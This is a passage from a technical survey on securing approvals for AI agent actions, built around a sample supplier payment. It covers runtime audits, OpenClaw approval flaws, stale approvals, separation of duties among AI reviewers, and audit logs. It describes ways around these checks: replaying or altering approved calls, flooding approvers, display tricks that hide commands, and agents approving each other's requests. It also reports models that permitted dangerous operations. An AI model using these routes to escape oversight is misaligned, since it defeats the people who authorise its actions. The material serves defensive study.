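Tamarin checked 53 statements and returned the expected verdict on all of them, including some that were meant to fail. When the researchers removed an assumption or a safeguard, Tamarin found the attack they had predicted. Without honest registration, for instance, the agent registers its own passkey and approves its own requests. If the page isn't honest, the officer reads the card for one payment but signs for another.

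The model assumes that the gateway is trustworthy and that nobody can find two actions with the same SHA-256 digest. It leaves out the free text that a grant may allow. The proofs cover the protocol but not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it, so a programming error could still break a property that Tamarin proved.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approvals

Few developers build a gateway like ASU. Most use the approval feature in their agent runtime, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes in 2026, testing nine and reviewing OpenClaw's code without running it. One of the nine, smolagents, had no built-in approval feature.

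The binding test checked whether someone who could resume a paused run, or write to the database where the runtime saved it, could change the approved action. A runtime passed if it resisted both attacks and got a partial result if it resisted only the first. Of the eight runtimes where binding could be measured, three passed, one got a partial result and four failed.

| Runtime | Result | What happened |
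|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejected a resumed run with different details |
| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | It ran exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The details stayed on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejected mismatched confirmations, but someone who could edit saved sessions could change the details |
| LangGraph | Fail | It ran whatever details the saved state contained when the run resumed |
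| Agno | Fail | It had the same weakness as LangGraph |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It took the details from a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI, tool approval | Fail | Code that ran after the approval could change the details |

The researchers rated the CrewAI weakness as minor. An earlier report had described the Agno problem in versions up to 3.0.9, but the same test still succeeded on version 3.1.3, the latest the researchers tested. The fix for all four failures is to store the approved call and execute only that call.

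Five runtimes also allowed an approval to be used twice. In normal operation they accepted each approval only once, but restoring an earlier saved state and resuming the run executed the action again, because the restore erased the record that the approval had been used. Storing that record separately from the saved state would prevent this.

None of the ten runtimes produced a signed approval record that an outsider could verify, though this finding is based on their code and documentation, not on tests. The audit covers only the features the runtimes supply, so a company that itself stores the approved call and restricts who can resume a run may already have closed several of these gaps.

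### The second device and the flood of requests

ASU's phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. The two gave the same result in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The other three comparisons differed only because the phone version offered "allow similar" grants. These grants helped an attentive simulated approver but hurt a careless one, who let a payment-stretching attack through 70 percent of the time, up from 30 percent.

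However, the experiments didn't include a compromised computer display, so they couldn't show the main benefit of a separate phone. The researchers also think the phone is worthwhile when the company must later prove an approval to an outsider.

ASU was much less effective against repeated requests. It allows only one pending card per session, three per user and six calls a minute. Flooding a simulated approver succeeded every time without these limits and about half the time with them. Each request the limits allowed gave the attacker another chance of a careless "yes", even though the card was accurate.

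Asking for fewer approvals might help if the remaining ones cover the right actions. Kodathala and colleagues modelled an approver who became more careless with each request in a ten-task session.

| Actions that need approval | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| All | 35% |
| Only those with large amounts or new payees | 31% |

Most of the last figure, 25 percentage points, came from actions that the policy allowed without asking. The table shows that asking about everything can waste the approver's attention, but it isn't a reason to prefer the last policy, because the ranking of the three policies also changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

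### What OpenClaw's approvals left out

The digest protects only the details it includes. In 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a series of flaws in which an approval for a command omitted a detail or the screen showed something different from what ran.

| Fixed in | What could differ from the approval | What the digest must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.23 | The computer that ran the command | The target machine |
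| 2026.2.25 | The program, because the approval text omitted a space | The exact arguments |
| 2026.2.26 | The settings that the command received | The environment |
| 2026.3.11 | The outer program that ran the displayed command | The complete argument list |
| 2026.5.18 | The end of a very long command | The full displayed text |

The target-machine flaw affected operators who controlled several computers through one gateway. According to OSV, an approval for one computer could work on another because OpenClaw hadn't recorded which computer the operator meant. The repaired version stores the computer's identity with the request and rejects the approval if the computer doesn't match.

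A program's environment is the set of named values it receives when it starts, and these values can change what the program does. OSV's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026) describes approvals that remained valid after these values changed. OpenClaw now ties each approval to the command's arguments, its working directory, the agent's session and a hash of the environment. It also rejects approvals in an older format that lacked this information. OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 2.6 out of 10, partly because few installations relied on the feature.

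The flaw in the exact arguments scored 8.8. GitLab reports that OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of arguments when it prepared the text for approval, but ran the original arguments. Two program names that differed only by a final space looked the same to the approver, so trimming text for display is safe only if the approval is tied to the original arguments.

Another flaw involved a wrapper, a program that starts another program. OSV describes an approval screen that showed only the inner command while OpenClaw ran the wrapper too, so an attacker who could choose the wrapper could run their own code. CVELogic's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) describes the repair, which ties the approval to the exact arguments that run and shows the inner command only as a secondary preview. In July, GitLab published a related flaw in which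 OpenClaw approved one set of arguments for a wrapper but rebuilt a different set before running it.

In the last flaw in the table, OpenClaw shortened very long commands on the approval screen but ran the full text, according to GitLab, which scores the flaw at 8. The approver could see a harmless beginning and miss the rest. According to NVD, the attacker needed to be an authenticated user. A digest of the full command wouldn't have solved this alone, because the approver would have signed text that wasn't on the screen. If a command is too long to display, the safe choice is to refuse it or make the approver open the whole text.

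These repairs added missing details one at a time. Hashing the whole stored action and requiring a developer to justify any omission is safer. For payment 4471, the digest should cover the paying and receiving accounts, the bank connection, whether the system is in live or test mode, and the complete payment note. If the action refers to a file, the digest should include a hash of the file's contents, because someone could replace the file without changing its name.

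### When a correct approval goes stale

An approval can become wrong even when the action hasn't changed. Suppose the company has $75,000 in the bank and the treasury officer approves the $48,000 payment on condition that at least $20,000 remains. At noon the payment would leave $27,000. A $15,000 payment to another supplier settles at 12:30, so making the $48,000 payment now would leave $12,000. Payment 4471 still has the same digest, and the officer's signature is still valid.

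*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats this as a familiar programming fault in which software checks a fact and acts after the fact has changed. Simultaneous requests checked against the same spending total have this fault, and human review lengthens the gap between the check and the action. Other requests may run while one waits for approval, so the system has to check the waiting request again after the reviewer answers and deny it if it no longer fits the budget.

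A short expiry time reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. After the same fixed delay, the correct decision had changed in 5.3 to 48.4 percent of cases, depending on the system. The paper therefore recommends pairing every approval with a rule for deciding whether it is still valid when used, and a safe fallback if it isn't.

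For the payment, the executor would need to check several facts that the digest can't keep up to date.

| What changes after approval | Does the digest change? | Check just before payment |
|---|---|---|
| The bank balance falls | No | Is the required reserve still there? |
| The clerk cancels or revises the instruction | No | Is this the latest instruction? |
| The treasury officer loses authority over payments | No | Does current policy still accept this approval? |
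| The company blocks the supplier | No | May the company still pay this supplier? |

It makes more sense to put a condition such as "leave at least $20,000" in the signed action than to put the exact bank balance in the digest, because every unrelated payment would change that balance and cancel the approval. As with spending totals, the executor must check the condition against the current balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

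Deng and colleagues tested stale approvals with simulated banking tools in version 3.1.12 of Agno. They ran each test 16 times with each of three language models, including controls in which nothing changed. In one test, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve remained, and another authorised payment then used up the money. In a second, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. In a third, approved work was passed to a delegate that also had to respect an earlier refusal.

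| Result, in number of runs | GPT-6.1-Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ran after the reserve was gone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Old transfer ran after the person withdrew it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Newly approved transfer didn't run | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Delegate left approved work undone | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The first two rows are the same for every model. In each case, the four runs were all the runs in which the person had approved the transfer and the situation then changed. The main cause was the runtime, which resumed the old approved call before it processed the new message, so even a model that understood the withdrawal could not stop the transfer. The fix is to record the withdrawal where the executor checks, as well as in the conversation.

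The researchers adapted the procedure for two of the models, so the last two rows don't compare them fairly. The tests also used a few deliberately difficult situations, so they don't show how often stale approvals occur in companies.

Runtimes can also lose valid approvals. When a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply, Google ADK carried out only one in all three tasks with each model. CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after restoring certain paused workflows, although it had saved the approvals. With its scheduling repaired, it carried out all 672. Losing an approval is safer than carrying out rejected work, but a lost approval for a cancellation can leave a harmful action running, and a person who sees nothing happen may approve the same payment twice.

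In *Guarded Commits*, the final check also covers the path the workflow took. The component that holds the credentials compares the approval record with that path, the reviewed material and the policy version. In tests on artificial workflow plans, a validator rejected every plan with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of step or an unguarded path. The researchers also replayed 271,035 recorded cases from three public datasets, but they didn't test the design on a live system.

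### A right to execute once

EffectMatch, a runtime for agents that change databases and call online services, makes each approval valid for one action, once, under current conditions. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. If the company blocks the supplier after approving the change, EffectMatch does not make the change, because the approval belongs to an earlier state of the task.

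Before the action starts, EffectMatch checks that the approval came from the designated source and still fits the current task, plan and policy. It then claims the approval in one indivisible step, so a second worker or a retry can't reuse it. The approval stays used even if the program crashes after the claim. The company may then have to approve the payment again, but the crash can't make one approval authorize two payments.

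EffectMatch also checks what the action did. Updating the invoice might trigger a hidden database rule that sends a notification nobody approved. The digest of the update would match, and the database would report success. EffectMatch instead has the application list the approved changes, A, in advance. It runs the update without making it permanent, collects the actual changes, E, and applies this rule:

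commit ⇔ (the approval is current and claimed) ∧ (E is complete) ∧ (E = A)

In the example, A contains only the invoice change, while E also contains the notification. Because the two differ, EffectMatch undoes both changes and stops any work that depends on them. Just before committing a matching result, EffectMatch checks again that the conditions still hold and that nobody has replaced the result it inspected.

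Zhang and colleagues wrote the approved results for 15 public tasks before running the tasks, then introduced faults such as missing, altered or extra changes. EffectMatch rejected all 144 incorrect results and saved all 45 correct ones. Removing individual checks showed what each one had prevented.

| Check removed | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Compare the result with the approval | All 144 incorrect results became permanent |
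| Verify the source of the approval | All 20 approvals from an untrusted source worked |
| Use each approval once | All 20 replays repeated the action |
| Tie the approval to this attempt | All 45 attempts with an approval for another attempt succeeded |
| Tie the final permission to the inspected result | All 20 substituted results became permanent |

The system was designed to catch these faults, so the perfect scores don't show how it would handle an unexpected one. In a separate test on 18 tasks, the checks added about a millisecond to a typical task. The larger burden is describing every permitted change in advance. The agent can't write that list, since a compromised agent would include the changes it was trying to make.

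A bank transfer is harder to protect than a database update because the company usually can't make the transfer, inspect the result and then undo it. For services that don't allow this, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved details, sends it through a controlled gateway and reads back the result. If the result is wrong or uncertain, EffectMatch blocks dependent work and doesn't resend the request, but it can't recover money that has already been sent.

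## Separation of duties when reviewers are software

The checks described so far make sure that the executor does only what somebody approved. If human reviewers take hours to answer, a company will want to replace some of them with software agents. But separation of duties grew out of accounting, and some of the reasons it works for people don't hold for agents.

### The classical rule and its formal version

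Separation of duties is meant to keep any one person from having enough authority to commit a fraud alone. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999), in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, give the example of a tax refund. A clerk prepares the cheque, two managers approve it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a different clerk issues or voids the cheque.

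An office can test some of these constraints before any refund starts. For example, if it employs only one manager, no cheque can get two approvals. Other constraints depend on what has already happened. For example, a clerk may prepare some cheques and issue others, but may not issue a cheque they prepared. Bertino and colleagues expressed such constraints in a logic language and designed a planner that assigns people to tasks without violating the constraints.

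Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints*, use a more compact form. A plan assigns one user to every step. If π(s) is the user who performs step s, then:

plan π is valid ⇔ (for every step s, π(s) may perform s) ∧ (π meets every constraint)

Separation of duties between steps s and s′ is the constraint π(s) ≠ π(s′). The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether any valid plan exists.

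### Three steps and three reviewers

Suppose the $48,000 payment now has three steps, and company policy requires a different person for each. Three people are available.

| Reviewer | Check the invoice | Finance approval | Treasury approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | Yes | No | No |

There are 27 ways to assign three people to three steps, but only four respect these permissions.

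| Check the invoice | Finance approval | Treasury approval | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Ben | No, Ana acts twice |
| Ana | Ben | Ben | No, Ben acts twice |
| Cleo | Ben | Ben | No, Ben acts twice |
| Cleo | Ana | Ben | Yes |

Suppose Ana opens the invoice first and checks it. She has permission and hasn't broken any constraint, but now only Ben can give the finance approval, which leaves nobody for treasury. Crampton and colleagues therefore want the system to confirm two things before it lets a user act, that the user may perform the step and that the workflow can still finish if they do. The second condition would prevent Ana from checking the invoice, leaving that step for Cleo.

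*A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) explains that when a workflow is stuck, an administrator can either give somebody extra permission, which breaks the policy, or cancel the run, which stops the work. In an approval chain, this also creates an opening for workflow redirection. Anyone who can influence which tasks reviewers receive can leave a payment without a treasury reviewer, and a hurried administrator may then appoint a stand-in.

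Absences cause the same problem. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) uses "resiliency" to mean the ability to finish a workflow when some users are missing. The workflow in this example has no resiliency, because the only valid plan needs all three people. Adding a fourth reviewer with permission for all three steps would cover any one absence that the company knows about before the payment starts.

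Wang and Li also proved that the satisfiability problem is NP-complete, even if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different users. No known method is fast on every large case. Approval chains are small, however. Five hops and 20 reviewers give 3.2 million possible plans, and a computer can try them all.

### When two reviewers are really one

Requiring two different reviewers can fail even when both are human. Wang and Li point out that close relatives are much more likely to collude, so a policy should require reviewers with no conflict of interest. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2012) includes a similar constraint that two steps need users from different organisational units.

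The problem is more common with agents, because a company can create as many identities as it likes and run them all on the same model. If agents replaced the three reviewers, for example, all three could be one model under different identities.

| Agent's job | Owner | Model | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the invoice | Accounts | X | Key 1 |
| Finance approval | Finance | X | Key 2 |
| Treasury approval | Treasury | Y | Key 2 |

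The agents have different names and different owners, so a rule that compares either will accept them. But the first two run on the same model, so one planted sentence may fool both. The finance and treasury agents share a key, so a thief who steals it can produce both approvals. A stricter constraint on any two separated steps would be:

π(s) ≠ π(s′) ∧ owner(π(s)) ≠ owner(π(s′)) ∧ model(π(s)) ≠ model(π(s′)) ∧ credential(π(s)) ≠ credential(π(s′))

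Under this constraint, the three agents have no valid plan. The company would have to give the treasury agent its own key and move one of the other two to a different model, or keep a person at one of the steps.

Agents can also approve one another's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis arguing that a person can't approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other". The accounts agent might start a helper and ask it for approval, or two agents might take turns proposing and approving payments so that neither approves its own.

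The classical rule lets a clerk prepare one cheque and issue another, so two clerks could issue each other's fraudulent cheques. They would have to trust each other, and either could refuse or report the plan. Two agents that take instructions from the same source don't need to agree on a plan, because one bad instruction can direct both.

The usual safeguard compares the requester's identity with the approver's. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents read, doesn't let authors approve their own versions, and enforces this rule on the server so that a faulty client can't bypass it. This stops direct self-approval, but not approval by a helper with its own identity. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, never lets an agent issue grants to itself but does let it issue them to its children. A company using such a runtime for payments would have to prevent an agent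 from granting approval rights to a child and then sending that child a payment request.

The rule that bars requesters from approving their own payments should also bar every agent that a requester created, configured or can instruct. Two agents that approve each other's payments are harder to catch because each payment looks fine by itself. Dos Santos and Ranise describe research on constraints that span several runs of a workflow, which could detect such pairs. It is simpler to separate the roles permanently, so that an agent that proposes payments never approves any.

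### What independence should mean

Engineers who verify critical software have had to define independence for decades. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts three kinds of independence from the engineering standard IEEE 1012 to agents that write and check software. The last column applies them to the treasury agent.

| Kind | Requirement | In the payment chain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewer doesn't share the proposer's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use another model | The treasury agent reads the supplier's record itself |
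| Managerial | The proposer's software can't start, configure or stop the reviewer | The workflow calls the treasury agent, and the accounts agent can't |
| Incentive | The reviewer's goal doesn't depend on the proposer's success | The company doesn't reward the treasury agent for payments that go through |

A reviewer also needs the power to stop the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a score given afterward may show whether a task succeeded but prevent no harm. In its sample of 63 published agent artifacts, many described tests, critics or judges, but only four clearly showed that the validator was independent. The paper warns that a human reviewer isn't automatically independent either, since the actor may have written the summary that the reviewer reads.

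Sion and April tested how much a fresh conversation and a different model each contribute to catching faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. Verifiers in new conversations then wrote more tests, starting from the specification before they saw the code. The researchers had prepared 46 faulty versions of the services and measured how many each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

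| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

Starting a fresh conversation helped, but changing the provider added nothing. The study compared only one pair of models, though, so GPT-5.5 may just have been weaker at this task. All of the gain came from two of the three services. The result suggests that a treasury agent, whichever model it runs on, should work out the expected payee and amount from the purchase order before it reads the payment request.

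### Shared mistakes between models

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of bad payments will get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the bad payments that got past the first, 5 percent will get past both.

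Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but provide less of a check on each other.

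In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often. An approval chain that accepts a payment when most of its agents agree could likewise approve a payment that one agent had correctly objected to.

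Review can also fail because each model is too lenient or too strict. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed correct and incorrect computer code. Seven of them accepted 77 to 95 percent of the incorrect code. The other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. One way to combine the two kinds of error is Youden's J:

J = (share of wrong work rejected) + (share of correct work accepted) − 1

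A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. The reviewers had limited information, so they might do better with test results or more context. Still, a company shouldn't assume a second agent's review is worth much until it has measured how well that agent reviews.

### Testing separation on 313 cases

In September 2026, Jing tested a design that separates an agent from the power to act. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules. Each approval works once and covers the exact contents of the file that will run.

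The benchmark has 313 cases.

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 |
| Forbidden operations in disguise | 122 |
| Changed actions, and forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Broken parts, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

Jing first tried the simplest alternative, telling the model to require approval before anything dangerous. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted the operation in 349 of the 447 usable answers about openly dangerous operations, or 78.1 percent.

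That figure needs care because Jing's headline results count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request. This is realistic when the agent can answer its own question, but if a person had to answer, some of those operations would not have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright. It asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls and told the system to go ahead in the rest.

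Jing then compared eight variants of the design using the same scoring. The table shows five. Attack success is the share of 117 disguised operations that got through, excluding five that could never have run.

| Variant | Attack success | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Run every command | 98.3% | 0% |
| Check the command's text against rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, with single-use approvals | 30.8% | 0% |
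| The same, checking the file again before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

When it checked the file again, the system blocked 90.3 percent of changed or reused approvals, up from 61.3 percent. The added check made no difference to disguised commands because it addresses a different attack.

The result in the last row is due to the sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files a program can change. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past every other defense. In a payment chain, giving the bank credentials only to the executor has a similar effect.

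The sandbox also caused all the refusals of normal work, which affected six of 54 tasks. It let agents write to fewer places than the gate did, so some tasks failed after the gate had approved them. Making the two sets of limits match should prevent many of these refusals without weakening the gate.

The 7.7 percent comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those 66 (7.6 percent) took effect. The rates nearly match, but the model had predicted that five other commands would succeed. One of the commands that took effect deleted a file outside the permitted area, which was impossible under the model. The overall reduction is therefore more believable than any prediction about a particular command.

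All the tests ran on one Windows computer, and Jing designed both the system and the benchmark. The three models were tested on only a sample of the cases, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the eight variants. Most importantly for approval chains, the study left out collusion between agents. The results support separating a model from a gate made of fixed rules, but they don't show whether one model can safely approve another's requests.

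### Fifteen language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors as approvers. They gave each model the user's original request and one proposed action, and asked it to approve or deny the action. The cases were 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, such as an unusually large payment that the user had asked for. Each model judged every case four times in each of three formats, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

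| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A trusted card built from the action itself | 98% | 16% |

The individual catch rates were 13 to 52 percent with the description and 90 to 100 percent with the card. In the earlier example of an email with a hidden blind copy, all 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused when they saw the card. The description contained nothing to object to, so a more capable model would not have helped.

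Most of the wrong refusals came from how the researchers built the test. They had replaced the text of messages with placeholders, and models objected to sending a placeholder instead of a real report. These objections explain 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, and without them the rate of wrong refusals would be about 2 percent. The catch rate depends much less on the placeholders and would still be 92 percent if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss.

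The difference between refusing 16 percent and 2 percent of harmless requests matters because most requests are harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 requests a company receives are attacks, an approver that catches 98 percent of attacks will miss about one attack in every 5,000 requests. It will also refuse about 160 harmless requests per 1,000 at the higher rate, or 20 at the lower one. The number could be smaller in practice, since the harmless cases in the test were chosen to look suspicious.

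The 98 percent is probably too optimistic for payments. The test had only 34 cases, which the researchers wrote by hand, and only one of its eight attack types used persuasive text to try to influence the reviewer. Each model also received the user's true request to compare with the action. In the $48,000 example, the reviewer might have only the supplier's invoice to compare the payment with, so it would miss a false account number on the invoice.

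This also helps explain why the models did much better here than when they reviewed code. Comparing a recipient with the one the user named is far easier than judging whether a program is correct. Automated reviewers look most promising where the company can give them a trustworthy record and a specific comparison to make.

### What to automate

Part of the case for automated reviewers is that they are fast and cheap. Kodathala and colleagues spent $8.48 on model charges for their whole test, about a tenth of a cent per decision. Jing's charges averaged 22 cents, and the most expensive model cost 400 times as much as the cheapest. Both averages are low compared with the cost of a treasury officer's time, and a program can also answer at night.

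A software reviewer needs limits on repeated requests, even though it doesn't get tired. If it misses 2 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 64 percent.

The evidence on consistency is mixed. In the approver test, each model gave the same answer in all three of its more variable runs on at least 91 percent of the items. In Jing's test, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, even at the setting meant to make their output most repeatable. The models there could also ask for confirmation, which may have made their answers less stable.

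Fixed rules always give the same answer for the same facts and policy, so *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks such checks above a model's judgement. But they catch only what somebody thought to write down. Jing found that text rules missed disguised commands that a model might understand, while models were fooled by phrases that sounded like authorisation.

A payment chain can use both a model and a treasury officer if the model is an added step that can stop a payment but can't replace the officer's approval. Microsoft's approval design for agents also doesn't count a model's output as human approval, according to Kodathala and colleagues. For the $480 printer-paper order, the company could reasonably name a model as the only approver, because the spending limit caps the loss if the model is wrong.

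Letting a model stop payments also risks blocking valid ones. When Sion and April treated every failed test as a reason to block a release, the best-performing verifier blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. Many of those tests had failed only because the researchers' software couldn't run them. After they fixed that, the verifier still blocked eight. A model that refuses a payment should therefore have to name the field that doesn't match and the record it used, so that a person can settle the question quickly.

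## Records that show a request was diverted

A diverted payment may look like any other, so an auditor needs records that can expose it weeks later. A wrongly refused payment, by contrast, gets noticed because somebody is waiting for the money.

### What to record

For each approval, AWS advises logging the reviewer's identity, the notification and response times, the operation, the decision and any escalation. Those fields show who answered, but not whether policy required that person's approval. To find a diversion, investigators also need a record of the required approvers and the version of the policy that determined them.

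| Field | Record for payment 4471 | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and delegates | Accounts clerk, accounts agent, submission agent | Workflow |
| Policy version and facts | Version 7; supplier payment of $48,000 | Router |
| Required approvers | Finance controller, then treasury officer | Router |
| Actual approvers | A permanent employee ID for each decision | Approval application |
| Channel | Approval page on a registered phone | Approval application |
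| Action digest | Hash of the complete payment | Approval application and executor, separately |
| Token identifier | A label for each resume token | Workflow |
| Times | Request sent, decision received, payment sent | Whichever component acted |
| Outcome | The bank's reference number | Executor and bank |

The log should contain only a label for each resume token, never the token itself.

The digest is useful only if the company also keeps the full payment details, since nobody can recover them from it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query, so an auditor knows that something happened but can't reconstruct it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed rules that an IETF working group has since adopted as a draft. The rules require seven kinds of information in each audit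 record, including the agent, the person it represents and the authorisation decision. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the seven don't include details such as the recipient.

Authority also changes over time. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate record for each change in permissions, with the old state, the new state, the cause and the person responsible. Without such records, an auditor in December may not know who was a treasury officer in March.

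### Comparing three lists

Reconciliation compares the approvals that policy required, the decisions that arrived and the payments that the bank made. For a payment e, the rule is:

e is accounted for ⇔ for every hop r in Route(facts of e, policy then in force), there is an approval d with (d.hop = r) ∧ (d.approver ∈ Approvers(r)) ∧ (d.digest = digest of e) ∧ (d.time < e.time) ∧ (no other payment uses d)

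Suppose the controller approves payment 4471 at 10:12, the treasury officer approves it at 14:30, and the bank pays at 14:31. The table compares this payment with four diversions. In every row, policy requires both the controller and the treasury officer to approve.

| What happened | Decisions in the workflow's log | Payments by the bank | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | Controller, treasury officer | One | None |
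| Forged callback | Controller, treasury officer | One | The approval application has no record of the officer's decision |
| Inserted hop | Controller, pre-check | One | The officer's approval is missing, and policy doesn't mention a pre-check |
| Wrong reviewer | Controller, operations manager | One | The manager isn't on the list for the second hop |
| Reused approval | Controller, treasury officer | Two | One pair of approvals, two payments |

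When a workflow accepts a forged callback as genuine, its own log contains nothing unusual, so the workflow and the approval application need separate logs.

Like the executor, the auditor should work out the required approvals from scratch, in this case using the bank's payment data and the company's supplier records. If the accounts agent had mislabelled the payment as an internal transfer, the router's log would just repeat the router's mistake.

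Zhao recommends checking the bank statement against the approvals to find payments that nobody approved. The reverse check finds payments that should have gone out but didn't, perhaps because someone diverted the request or it expired.

The result also depends on whether the logs are complete. Under Zhao's rules, one large payment without the officer's approval contradicts the claim that two people approve every large payment, provided the approval log is complete for that period. If the company has lost part of the log, the claim is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake because the approval may have existed. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that covers every large payment, including a record that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter. The bank statement could serve as that record.

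Such an outside record also helps to find actions that bypassed every company log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines when one can estimate the number of such actions from the overlap between incomplete logs. With two activity logs alone, the estimated range included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the end state made the missing actions countable. For payments, that record is the bank statement, which lists each payment, so the auditor may not need an estimate.

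### Diversions that leave the records consistent

Some diversions pass every comparison in the previous table.

| Diversion | Why the records match | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a false account number | The approvers agreed to the payment that ran | Account details from an independent source |
| Stolen login and phone | The records name the treasury officer | Asking the officer to confirm a list of recent approvals |
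| Policy edited beforehand | The new version required only the controller | The history of policy changes and who approved them |
| Payment split into five | Taken alone, each payment needed only the controller | Totals by supplier and by invoice |
| False details on the approval page | The officer signed the digest of the payment that ran | The original purchase order |

To detect most of these diversions, the company has to compare its records with something outside the approval chain, such as the supplier's own account details or the officer's memory, because more detailed logging of the chain would not expose them. Sending each approver a monthly list of the approvals recorded under their name would take little work and could reveal a stolen account, as long as the thief can't intercept the list.

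### What a hash-chained log proves

A log can link all its entries with hashes, just as an approval chain links the decisions on one payment. If a payment's last approval is missing, the list of required approvals shows the gap. A log has no such list, so if its newest entry disappears, the remaining entries still verify and don't show the loss.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, produced this failure with a service that decides whether agents may use their tools. Shaw set the service's database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database once in each of five runs. The crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run, yet all five chains still passed verification. With the database's normal setting, which confirms an entry only after saving it to disk, five crashes erased no decisions.

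*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, explains that if an administrator rewrites the whole log, only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere can reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that when logs are kept within the operator's own systems, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

Even an outside copy of the log can't reveal an action that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

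### What signed receipts prove, and to whom

A signed receipt can prove one decision without the rest of the log.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside copy of the latest hash | Nobody has changed the entries up to that point | Anyone who has the log and trusts the holder of the copy | Entries that nobody wrote |
| Receipt with an HMAC tag | Someone with the shared key made it | Holders of the key | Which of them made it |
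| Receipt signed by the officer's phone | The registered phone signed this digest | Anyone with the public key | Who used the phone and what they saw |
| Receipt signed by the bank | The bank received this instruction | Anyone with the bank's public key | Whether anyone approved it |

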